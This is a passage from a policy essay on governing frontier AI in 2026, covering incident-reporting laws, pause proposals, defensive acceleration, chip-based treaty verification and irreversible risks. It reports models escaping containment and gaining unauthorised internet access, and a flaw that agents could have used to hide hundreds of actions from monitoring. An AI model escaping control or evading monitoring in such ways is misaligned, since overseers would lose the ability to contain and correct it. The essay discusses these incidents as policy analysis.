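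Bot Mutiny also notes that loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurt nobody wouldn't qualify under that criterion, though it might under another. Incidents without injuries are often the most useful to learn from, as airlines know from reporting near misses.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would go much further by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. As written, the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before lawmakers introduced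 the bill, meets neither condition.

The state laws may not last. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed a version that would keep more protective state laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but their Senate majority is 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and overriding a veto takes 67 senators. Any federal law will therefore need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

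### Slowing development

Calls to slow down grew during 2026, from the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July to Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. The order of the steps makes sense given Anthropic's changed policy on pauses. A developer could lose its lead by slowing down alone, but it gives up little by letting evaluators in, even if its rivals refuse to.

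OpenAI nevertheless paused training twice without an agreement. In August, it slowed its work after an unreleased model escaped the environment meant to contain it, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company paused again in September after another model gained limited internet access, and resumed on October 1.

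These pauses count against the view that competition rules out even a short delay. But they were much easier than the pauses most advocates want, because each dealt with a fault in OpenAI's own security, which the company had reasons to fix anyway, and the second lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said they had not verified this.

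Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to make the decision instead. Their bill, introduced in September, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced work until a new federal department had set safety rules. Companies would then need approval before deploying advanced systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison and that some current employees of AI companies support the bill.

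The proposed ban defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first part is vague, since computers already exceed people at many tasks. The second is closer to what the sponsors fear, but regulators would have to detect that ability before anyone used it. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts the ban with OpenAI's idea of gradually raising limits on intelligence as safety techniques improve. A limit that regulators can raise is easier to defend if safety research succeeds, but it is also easier for companies to weaken by lobbying than a permanent ban.

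The value of a slowdown depends on what people do with the extra time. If all leading developers worked at half speed for two years, new capabilities would arrive up to a year later. A year would have been enough for the EU to pass its amendment to the AI Act, which took eight months, but not the Act itself, which took 39. A grid operator could also replace its most vulnerable equipment in a year, if someone required it to.

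### Protective technology and who pays for it

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as better air filtration against epidemics and more secure software. This is a form of differential technological development, with the extra condition that the protection shouldn't give too much power to a central authority.

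AI can already help defend software. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. A year later, OpenAI used its agents to test its own defences and found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data.

The Brotli case also shows why finding flaws isn't enough. The Straits Times reports that the error had been corrected in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but that no new version came out at the time. Users therefore kept running the faulty version for months. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will address part of this problem from December 2027 by requiring makers of most connected products to provide security updates.

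Even free tools help only if someone installs them. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Several states and water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the requirement. In 2024, it reported that over 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected were violating basic requirements of an existing law, and that some were still using default passwords. An AI tool that finds flaws would do little for a utility that still uses default passwords. Small utilities may also lack the staff to use such tools, so a legal duty would probably need to come with a subsidy.

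Buterin himself came to rely on law for the most dangerous cases. In January 2025, he supported liability for AI and suggested a "soft pause" in case liability wasn't enough. Industrial AI chips would need fresh approval every week from several international bodies, and without it they would all stop. One approval would cover every chip, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country's chips and spare another's. Governments would still have to agree on who gives the approval, and chipmakers would have to build the shut-off mechanism into their chips years before anyone needed it.

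### How technology could support a treaty

A treaty to limit training would need similar tools, because each government would want proof that the others were complying. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The chips' owner would later give a record of the training run to inspectors, who would repeat parts of the run to check whether the fingerprints matched.

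Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If 1% of the declared chips took part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling can't find chips that a government never declared, so inspectors would also have to track sales from the factories. Finding undeclared chips gets harder as algorithms improve, because a run needs fewer chips and a smaller data centre is easier to hide. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as in the estimate cited earlier, a run that takes 100,000 chips today will take 12,500 in two years.

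Another tool checks where a chip is. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. The check could expose smuggling, but it wouldn't show who was renting the chip. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules in November 2026 partly because Chinese companies could use advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. A location check therefore has to be combined with a law that makes data centres identify their customers.

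Talks between the United States and China have not reached this level of detail. In September, the two governments agreed to what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

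Bessent first described the promise as applying to "any military decisions", then to "major" military operations. The difference matters for systems such as missile defences, which may have to fire within seconds. Either version would be very difficult to verify. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but they can't see whether an officer considered a computer's advice or simply pressed a button. A limit on large training runs would be easier to check, because the data centres use a lot of electricity and the chips come from a few factories.

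The governments also pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but the article says there was no major breakthrough. Nothing they announced would slow AI development in either country. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead, and that the promise on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. The governments may have been able to agree on that promise because keeping an officer involved would not set either side back in the AI race, as a limit on training would.

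### Harms that cannot be undone

Adaptation works best when people can learn from mistakes. Britain took decades to reduce smoking and pedestrian deaths, and many people died in the meantime. If AI-assisted fraud costs $10 billion in its first year, and society learns enough each year to cut the next year's loss by 30%, the total will never exceed about $33 billion. Society can't learn this way from a harm that permanently ends its ability to respond. Bernardi and colleagues accept that adaptation is particularly difficult for risks that become irreversible if left unchecked even briefly.

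Supporters of adaptation reply that people can prepare before the first disaster, as they do when they store vaccines. They also argue that many catastrophes require ordinary steps that other laws can block. For example, someone who wants to release an engineered virus still has to get the genetic material, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse to produce dangerous sequences. Restrictions on models fail too, since thieves can steal a model's weights and users can often remove its safeguards. If a restriction is the only protection, its first failure could lead to a disaster from which people can't recover.

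These replies are persuasive reasons not to rely on restrictions alone, but they don't show that adaptation will be ready in time. In a hypothetical case, the risk of an irreversible disaster is 1% a year. A restriction cuts the risk to 0.2% but fails after five years because too many people can build the system by then. Adaptation takes five years to prepare and then also cuts the risk to 0.2%.

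| Measures | Chance of disaster within 20 years |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18% |
| Restriction only | 15% |
| Adaptation only | 8% |
| Both | 4% |

A temporary restriction does little on its own, but it halves the remaining risk if society uses the five years to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues similarly recommend that companies release models in stages, so that others have time to adapt. They also suggest giving defenders the most capable systems while attackers have only older ones.

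The result depends on adaptation eventually working. That assumption is plausible for attacks on a power grid, less certain for engineered pandemics, and weakest for AI systems that escape human control. Bernardi and colleagues suggest taking power away from harmful AI decision-makers as a "remedy", but a system that people can still remove from power hasn't fully escaped. Their examples of "defence" include making sure that AI systems follow our wishes even when people can't supervise them. This mostly changes what developers build, so by their own definitions it belongs at the development step.

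For this risk, advocates of adaptation would have to show either that such systems are a long way off, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, or that people could still switch them off after things had gone wrong. Otherwise, protection has to come before anyone runs such a system, through safer design or a law that stops its development. The law would have to bind every developer capable of building such a system, including those in countries that hadn't agreed to it.
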